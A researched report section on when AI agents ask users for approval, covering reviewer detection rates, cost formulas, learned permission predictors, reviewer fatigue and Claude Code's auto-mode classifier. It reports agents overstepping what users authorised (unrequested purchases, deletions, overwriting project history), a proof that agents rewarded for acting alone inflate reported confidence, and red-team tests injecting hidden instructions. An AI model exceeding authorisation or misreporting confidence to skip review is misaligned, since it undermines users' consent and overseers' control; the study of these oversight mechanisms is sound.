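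### What makes an action risky and what makes it feel risky

To compare people's reasons with the sources of harm, it helps to have a list of what makes an action risky. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, drew one up from earlier work on risk assessment and used it to test 20 AI models. It has six features:

- how harmful the direct result is
- how many people or things the action touches
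- how vulnerable they are
- how much else depends on them
- whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect
- whether anyone can undo it afterwards

The six items on the list overlap with the reasons people give. Practitioners ask whether they can undo a deletion, and Wu's participants guarded data about children. But the list leaves out whether the action fits the task, which separated approvals from refusals in Yan's experiment better than the kind of action did. An action that fits the task can still put thousands of customers at risk.

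Reviewers may also overlook how many people an action affects or how much depends on it. The refusal studies can't show whether reviewers do this, because most of them concern one person's trip, purchases or data. In the Australian breach figures, the number of people affected is one of the largest differences between a minor accident and a disaster.

Research on risk perception offers one explanation for such mismatches. *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes studies in which people rated dozens of hazards. Two groups of qualities explained much of how risky a hazard seemed. The first, which Slovic called dread, includes a lack of control, potential for catastrophe and fatal consequences. The second is unfamiliarity, which applies to hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American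 civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them 22nd. The experts' judgments followed estimates of annual deaths much more closely than the League members' did.

For agents, this would predict that reviewers often refuse actions that sound invasive or strange, such as reading private messages or taking full control of a computer. They would rarely refuse familiar actions, such as paying a known supplier or running an ordinary setup script, even when those actions cause the losses. That fits several of the mismatches described here.

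But Slovic studied hazards such as pesticides and nuclear power, and the experiments on agents were not designed to measure dread or unfamiliarity. Simpler explanations fit the same results. The home buyers could have paid the wrong account without any distorted sense of danger, because the email gave them no obvious reason for suspicion. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people caught more violations when the prompt gave them more facts. To show that dread has an effect of its own, researchers would have to hold the likely loss constant and vary how alarming or familiar the action sounds.

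Slovic argued that laypeople's idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns, such as control and fairness, that a count of deaths leaves out.

### When nothing is lost but the user objects

A person may refuse an agent's action because they have not agreed to it, whether or not it would do damage. Someone who doesn't want a lounge pass is right to refuse it even if the pass is cheap and refundable. If we judged refusals only by the losses they prevent, this one would count as a waste of time.

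The students who tried OpenClaw in a staged setting objected to some of its actions even though nobody lost anything. Pochampally and colleagues found that most of them considered the content of the agent's email to a professor adequate or good, but still objected that the agent had sent it without a review. One student thought sending it unchecked might be risky but wrote that the agent "did a good job with the information provided". Several were also concerned that the agent had read financial documents unrelated to a question about a tuition deadline.

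Refusals look much more accurate when judged by consent. In Yan's first group, about 87 percent of refusals stopped overreach, meaning an action the user had not asked for. That figure is high partly because 7 of Yan's 18 actions were overreach. If only one prompt in 20 concerned overreach and people judged as they did in the experiment, about a third of refusals would stop it. That share is still far higher than in the earlier example, where 0.45 percent of refusals stop a dangerous command.

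One weakness of consent as a standard is that every refusal can count as correct because the user did not want the action. Refusals then can't be used to measure how well people review. Yan avoided this problem by deciding in advance which actions the task authorized.

An approval can also fail to express consent. A person who clicks "yes" without reading has given little consent. The home buyers agreed to pay their attorneys, but the money went to a thief. In such cases, protecting consent and preventing harm both require that the person understand what they are approving.

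The most serious limit is that users can consent only for themselves. When an office worker approves an email with the wrong attachment, it harms the customer whose records are attached, who never saw a prompt. The Irish and Australian regulators count breaches of this kind. Even an employee who approves every action with a clear mind might expose thousands of other people.

Asking users for consent also takes up their attention, so a product that asks about everything they might object to could protect them less well from serious harm.

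### Refusals and recorded harm by kind of action

In the table, people's reluctance matches the harm well if they are most reluctant to approve the actions that caused the largest recorded losses. The refusal figures for messages, small purchases and the timesheet come from Yan's first group, who answered a prompt for every action.

| Kind of action | Evidence on refusals | Evidence on harm | Fit |
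|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 79% refused an unrequested public post, but 12% refused a call to an airport | Misdirected correspondence caused half of Irish breach notifications; misdirected email caused about 16% of Australian ones | Partial: people judge whether they want the message sent, but the harm often comes from a wrong recipient |
| Payments | About two-thirds refused small unrequested purchases; nearly all of Shimizu's annotators wanted to confirm final sales | $3.05 billion in reported losses from business email compromise in the US | Poor for fraud, because the payment looks like part of the task; unknown for ordinary shopping mistakes |
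| Deletions | 65% refused to delete an old timesheet; 23% of practitioners would never allow deletion | Individual cases, such as Replit's; 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse among 16,118 objections to coding agents | Unclear: caution suits the worst cases, but most deletions by coding agents seem recoverable |
| Data exposure | People often withheld passwords and passport details but shared unneeded data that sounded harmless | $1.3 billion in US losses from leaked or stolen personal data; $360 million from account takeovers | Good for passwords, uncertain for other data |
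| System access | 56% of practitioners would never grant full control, but a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks | $435 million in US losses from break-ins to obtain data; a few Australian attacks affected very large numbers of people | Good in what people say, poor in what many of them do |

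## Setting default autonomy from past approvals and refusals

An agent's default autonomy is the set of actions it may take without asking, unless the user changes the settings. Vendors could base it on past decisions and let the agent do whatever people nearly always approve. But a high approval rate isn't enough to justify removing an approval prompt, because a rare mistake may be serious enough that the agent should still ask, and people may have approved earlier requests without reading them.

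### When a prompt is worth its cost

Suppose there is a chance p that an action is unwanted, and that an unwanted action causes a loss L. If the agent simply acts, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, a reviewer with detection rate d stops that share of the unwanted actions, which reduces the expected loss by p × d × L. Each prompt also has a cost k, mostly the reviewer's time. Ignoring wrongful refusals for now, the agent should ask when:

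p × d × L > k

Suppose 1 percent of a certain type of action is unwanted, each unwanted action costs $50, and each prompt costs $0.10. Ten cents pays for about eight seconds of a person's time at $45 an hour, roughly how long Yan's participants spent on each prompt. Under these assumptions, prompting saves money only if reviewers catch more than 20 percent of unwanted actions. Yan's participants caught 60 percent, which would prevent $0.30 in losses per prompt. At 13.6 percent, the detection rate for dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, a prompt would prevent only about $0.07 in losses, less than it costs.

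| Chance that the action is unwanted | Loss if it runs | Saved per prompt at d = 0.60 | Saved per prompt at d = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 | $0.03 | $0.01 |
| 1% | $50 | $0.30 | $0.07 |
| 5% | $50 | $1.50 | $0.34 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $30.00 | $6.80 |

If each prompt costs $0.10, it is worth asking even the careless reviewer when the action is risky enough. But if only one action in a thousand is unwanted, it isn't worth interrupting the attentive reviewer when $50 is at stake.

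Wrongful refusals make asking less attractive. If reviewers refuse a share w of the wanted actions, and each such refusal costs c, the agent should ask when:

p × d × L > k + (1 − p) × w × c

Yan's first group refused about 6 percent of required actions. If each of those refusals cost $1 in delay and explanation, that would add about $0.06 per prompt, and asking the attentive reviewer would still save $0.14 overall. Asking loses money once a wrongful refusal costs more than about $3.40, as a refused booking easily could if the fare goes up.

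We can use the same arithmetic to check whether a more informative prompt is worth the extra reading time. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, prompts that explained an action's combined consequence raised the detection rate from 45 to 76 percent but took 17 seconds longer to answer. At $45 an hour, that is about $0.21 more per prompt. If 1 percent of actions are unwanted, the longer prompt pays for itself only when a mistake costs more than about $70, or somewhat more if we count the extra wrongful refusals.

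All of this assumes that reviewers catch cheap and expensive mistakes equally often. They may not, since the costliest payments in the FBI's records looked like ones the victims had meant to make. A vendor that measured how often reviewers catch unwanted lounge passes would then overestimate how well a prompt prevents fraud.

### When to block instead of asking

Asking a reviewer for approval still leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L, because the reviewer misses some unwanted actions. When L is very large, this loss can far exceed the cost of forbidding the agent from taking the action and having a person do it.

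An agent might propose to delete records from a company's live database, with a 1 percent chance that the deletion is a mistake costing $100,000. If a reviewer catches 60 percent of such mistakes, the expected loss is $400 per deletion. If the company blocks the agent from deleting live records, an employee has to do it by hand, which might cost $20. Asking a reviewer is cheaper than blocking only if the reviewer catches more than about 98 percent of the mistakes. This assumes that the employee is much less likely than the agent to delete the wrong records, which is plausible if they have to look up the records themselves.

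Averages are also a poor guide when a single loss would be ruinous. If an agent sends someone's life savings to a thief, the thousands of approval prompts that person avoided don't make up for the loss.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a mathematical model to prove the stronger conclusion that detection and reversal cannot make the risk of irreversible harm acceptable, so only prevention works. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, but a permission prompt can if the reviewer is paying attention. The theorem therefore supports blocking an action over checking it afterwards, but the choice between blocking it and asking a reviewer first still depends on the detection rate.

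Nagaraj and Lee also argue that removing a dangerous capability keeps working as attackers improve, whereas detection has to improve with them. This is a good reason to block actions an attacker would want to trigger, such as transfers to new accounts, even if reviewers currently catch most fraudulent ones.

A block is cheap only if it is narrow, since broad bans like those in Yan's experiment also stop required actions.

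### Predicting what a person would share

If a program could predict a reviewer's answer, the agent could skip the prompt. Wu and colleagues built a predictor from the choices people made while training the imaginary assistant MIRA. It gives a language model the person's earlier decisions and a description that includes their age range, education and attitudes to AI and privacy. It also uses collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations, to predict the person's choices from those of similar participants. The language model receives the most confident of these predictions and then decides whether to share the data.

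The predictor matched people's answers 85.1 percent of the time. People agreed to share in 69 percent of the test decisions, so a program that always shared would have scored 69 percent. The predictor's accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when it was confident, but it was confident about only 25.9 percent of the requests. A product that acted only on confident predictions would still have to ask people about the other three-quarters.

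Accuracy depended heavily on having some of a person's earlier decisions. It was 66.9 percent for people with none, slightly worse than always sharing, and 77.7 percent for people with decisions from one to four tasks.

The predictor would have released 15 percent of the data that people never wanted to share. It was most accurate about data that can do little damage, and got every answer right on hobbies and fitness goals. On payment details it was right only 59 percent of the time. Most of those mistakes were cautious, since it withheld the details in seven out of eight cases where the person would always have shared them. If the product asked the user in those cases instead of refusing, the main drawback would be an unnecessary prompt.

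A bigger limitation is that Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on "always share" and "never share" answers. They left out more than half of the participants' answers, which were one-time decisions with a request to be asked again. The 85 percent therefore measures how well the predictor identifies firm preferences. It doesn't show whether the predictor can tell when a person would say yes but still wants to be asked.

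### Learning one shopper's limits

The online shopping experiment by Shimizu and colleagues did include a "confirm first" answer. The researchers used the annotators' labels to learn where each person separated automatic purchase from the more cautious answers. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to estimate how much each fact on the card mattered to that person. One shopper might care mostly about returns and another about product reviews.

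Given 30 to 40 of a person's labels, the model predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Scores for individual annotators ranged from 0.61 to 0.93.

A useful baseline for such scores is an agent that never buys automatically. It would agree with about 75 percent of the fashion judgements and 50 percent of the hotel ones, because people allowed automatic purchase in only 25 and 50 percent of them. In a separate comparison, a version of the model that also drew on other annotators' labels reached 86 percent accuracy for fashion and 81 percent for hotels. The researchers also tried 80 combinations of an AI model and a general instruction, such as "just buy the best match". Even the best combination for each annotator reached only 74 and 64 percent. Adjusting an agent's general level of caution is therefore a poor substitute for learning what a particular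 person is cautious about.

But the learned boundary was still often too permissive. The annotator had allowed automatic purchase in only 63 to 65 percent of the cases where the boundary permitted it. In many of the other cases, the person probably wanted to confirm the purchase and would have approved it, so the financial harm might be small. Still, a shopper who wanted to be asked would find about a third of the automatic purchases presumptuous.

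The boundary also did not transfer between kinds of shopping. A model trained on one annotator's clothing labels and tested on hotels, or the other way round, scored 0.31 to 0.32 in predicting which of the three answers the person gave, about the same as random guessing. Models trained and tested on the same kind of shopping scored 0.83 to 0.91. The test covered only one person, a member of the research team who had labelled all 270 cases. Other shoppers might be more consistent, but until someone checks, a vendor shouldn't assume that permission to buy clothes helps predict what a shopper will allow for hotels.

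Shimizu and colleagues then turned each person's boundary into a policy card, a short list of rules such as "confirm first" for anything that can't be returned, and added it to the instructions of 16 AI models. Without the card, the models automatically bought 39 to 87 percent of the items that the person had not allowed them to buy automatically, compared with 11 to 48 percent with it. The card also led the models to ask in 32 percent of cases instead of 4 percent, but they held back from more purchases that the person would have let them make.

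The researchers derived the cards from the same cases they used to test the models, so the improvement shows that models partly follow a personal policy, but not that the policy fits future purchases. Even the best model ignored the policy in about one in nine of the cases that called for restraint. A firm limit would need enforcement outside the model, as with any written instruction.

### Turning decisions into rules

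*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that combines enforced rules with learned preferences. If a programmer tells the agent never to write to a certain folder, it shows how it has interpreted the rule, asks for confirmation and then enforces the rule in software. The agent adds softer advice, such as reusing existing code where possible, to the model's instructions when the advice is relevant.

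Hedwig also learns from approvals, refusals, corrections and how carefully the programmer reviews changes. A logistic regression uses 13 features to score each proposed action, including the size of the change, how much other code it affects and how often the programmer refused similar actions. In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a list for later inspection, and those below 0.20 triggered a prompt. The programmer can withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to the program's public interface, without erasing what Hedwig has learned about other areas.

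The researchers tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks, with invented histories for a cautious and a permissive programmer. For the cautious programmer, Hedwig asked about six of 11 changes, including all four that an AI judge thought needed a prompt. Claude Code, given written instructions to ask about such changes, asked about two of the four. For the permissive programmer, Hedwig asked four times when the judge thought no prompt was needed. This was a single run with no human users, so it shows that the mechanism works but doesn't show whether programmers would be safer or happier with it. Hedwig also doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible, so its score leaves out much of what determines L.

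Janus (Brigham et al., 2026) includes an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, its evaluation with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. For instance, a person who approves sending a colleague the minutes of one meeting may not want the agent to send the minutes of every meeting.

One of Hedwig's 13 features is the model's confidence in an action, and this feature gained the most weight from the programmer's history in the demonstration. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that an agent's reported confidence becomes unreliable if its training rewards both accurate confidence and acting without approval. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of success but may act alone only if it reports at least 90 percent. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty for exaggerating is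 the square of the difference between the two percentages, or 0.01. If the reward for acting alone is larger than 0.01 on the same scale, the agent does best by reporting 90 percent. Shukla and colleagues didn't train Hedwig's model this way. But a vendor that rewarded its agents for finishing work without interruptions could create this incentive, and should then estimate p from something other than the agent's report.

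### What a log of approvals leaves out

Hedwig shows fewer permission prompts to anyone who has approved at least 90 percent of past requests. Claude Code users approve 97 percent, so the typical user would count as permissive, whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig still prompts users about some risky changes, such as those to security-sensitive files. But the threshold illustrates why *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

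A rough calculation shows how little we can learn from a careless reviewer's approvals. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a user doesn't want the agent to take a certain kind of action. An attentive reviewer approves 94 percent of wanted actions and 40 percent of unwanted ones, as Yan's first group did. After five approvals from this reviewer, the chance that the action is unwanted falls to about 0.2 percent. A careless reviewer might approve 97 percent of wanted actions and 86.4 percent of unwanted ones. Five approvals then reduce the chance only to about 6 percent, although the two logs look identical.

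Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the five approvals are independent. Someone who approved the first prompt without checking it will probably do the same with the next four.

A log also omits actions that never led to a prompt, including those the user banned in advance. In a system that learns, this gap can grow. Once the agent stops asking about a kind of action, the user has no chance to refuse it, so the log may never contain evidence against a mistaken rule. The software could reduce this problem by continuing to ask about a small random sample of the actions it would otherwise allow.

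Vendors also can't easily fill the gaps in one person's log with other people's answers. When Shimizu and colleagues predicted an annotator's choices from everyone else's labels, scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.55 to 0.93 when they used the annotator's own labels. Using other people's answers worked better for private data. Wu and colleagues found that 70 percent of pairs of participants had similar preferences for at least 60 percent of the data types they both judged. But people disagreed most about sensitive items such as account credentials and passports, where a wrong default would matter most.

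### Getting better evidence from users

A vendor could ask people to judge examples when they have no task waiting, as the ZOZO annotators did. Forty labels at 15 seconds each would take ten minutes, which is reasonable for an agent that someone will use every day, but the person might have to repeat the exercise for each kind of purchase. Deliberate answers also don't always predict later ones, since Yan's participants often approved kinds of action they had earlier ruled out. Labels and live decisions can each be wrong, so when they disagree, there is good reason to ask the person again.

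Another remedy is to propose a narrow rule and let the user confirm it. Yan's suggestion of an "allow" rule for one familiar recipient would save prompts without allowing all correspondence. Confirming the rule also gives the user a moment to think about future cases, which approving a single email doesn't require. This remedy would help less if people confirmed rules as carelessly as they approve actions. A careless confirmation could even do more harm than a careless approval, because it would cover every later action of that kind.

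Users therefore need an easy way to change their minds. Michael and Roesner found that few of the research systems they reviewed let people edit or revoke permissions they had granted, though most of the commercial agents did.

For actions that users can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which they can cancel, or letting them undo the action afterwards. This could work better than a prompt that people approve by reflex. In the $50 example, if users noticed and reversed one unwanted action in five, an undo period would save $0.10 per action without requiring an answer each time, whereas asking the careless reviewer saves $0.07 and costs $0.10. Nobody has measured how many mistakes users would notice in time, and they might notice very few if the agent works while they sleep. Users also can't undo a phone call or the disclosure of a password.

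### How much to send to a reviewer

In the basic formula, the detection rate is fixed, but each extra prompt may make a reviewer less attentive to the next one. In June 2026, the independent researcher Emre Turan simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. An AI model scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the others ran automatically.

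The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews. After that, its reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent. Turan varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer and counted the dangerous ones that got through, either because they ran automatically or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to review | Danger that got through at that share | Danger that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
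|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds or three-quarters of them, because low-risk actions used up attention the reviewer needed for dangerous ones.

No human reviewers took part. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and compared the opinions of AI models playing personas. The result follows largely from the assumption that people get worse with every review after a certain point. Turan also labeled two-thirds of the actions dangerous, far more than in ordinary use, so the best shares in the table aren't a guide to how often a real product should ask.

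Anthropic's test with planted commands supports the general direction, since testers refused fewer of them as sessions went on. But even early in a session, testers caught only about 17 percent, less than the 20 percent needed to make asking worthwhile in the $50 example. Asking less often would help such reviewers mainly if the remaining prompts concerned riskier actions. If a filter removed enough harmless actions to raise p from 1 to 5 percent, reviewers would need to detect only 4 percent of dangerous actions to break even. The filter would have to be reliable, though, because any dangerous action it clears runs without review.

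### Automated review as the default

In Claude Code's auto mode, the filter also makes most of the final decisions. Anthropic says that reads, searches, edits inside the project folder and anything covered by a user's narrow allow-rules run immediately. Everything else goes to the classifier, including terminal commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again with more careful reasoning. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first check flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, but only 0.4 percent remained blocked after the second. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier towards a bad decision, which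 also avoids relying on the agent's stated confidence.

As of March 2026, more than 20 default rules told the classifier what to block. They fall into four groups:

- destroying data permanently or sending internal data outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs or changing the agent's own permissions
- trusting unfamiliar sources or destinations, for example by running code from an outside project or searching for passwords
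- skipping review or affecting other people, for example by releasing software to customers or changing a shared system

Users can edit these rules, add exceptions and list the services they trust. The classifier also considers what the user has asked for, and Anthropic set it to read requests narrowly. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorize the agent to make the change.

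After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running unattended.

In auto mode, some actions are blocked even if the user wants them. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own absolute bans. Anthropic chose to block these actions rather than ask about them, which is consistent with the calculation for large, irreversible losses.

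Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far in an employee's session, and it missed 17 percent of them. If it missed the same share in the $50 example, it would save about $0.41 per action, compared with $0.30 for the attentive human reviewer before subtracting the cost of the prompt. Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic selected them partly because an employee had refused the action, so they may leave out mistakes that people overlook.

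In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but inferred too much permission from something the user had said or approved earlier. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. Automated reviewers can therefore make the same mistake as a system that learns from approval logs.

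Outside testing has since helped improve the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs used hidden instructions to try to hijack three Claude models in auto mode, and all 720 attempts failed. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even with permission checks turned off, so the models themselves provided most of the protection.

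Auto mode mainly guards against serious harm and does less to prevent actions the user didn't agree to. The classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, so a programmer who objects to an unrequested one has to notice it afterwards. That is a reasonable trade-off for code, because version control can undo the edit. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. All of Anthropic's published test results for auto mode come from Claude Code, and mistakes in other apps may be harder to reverse.
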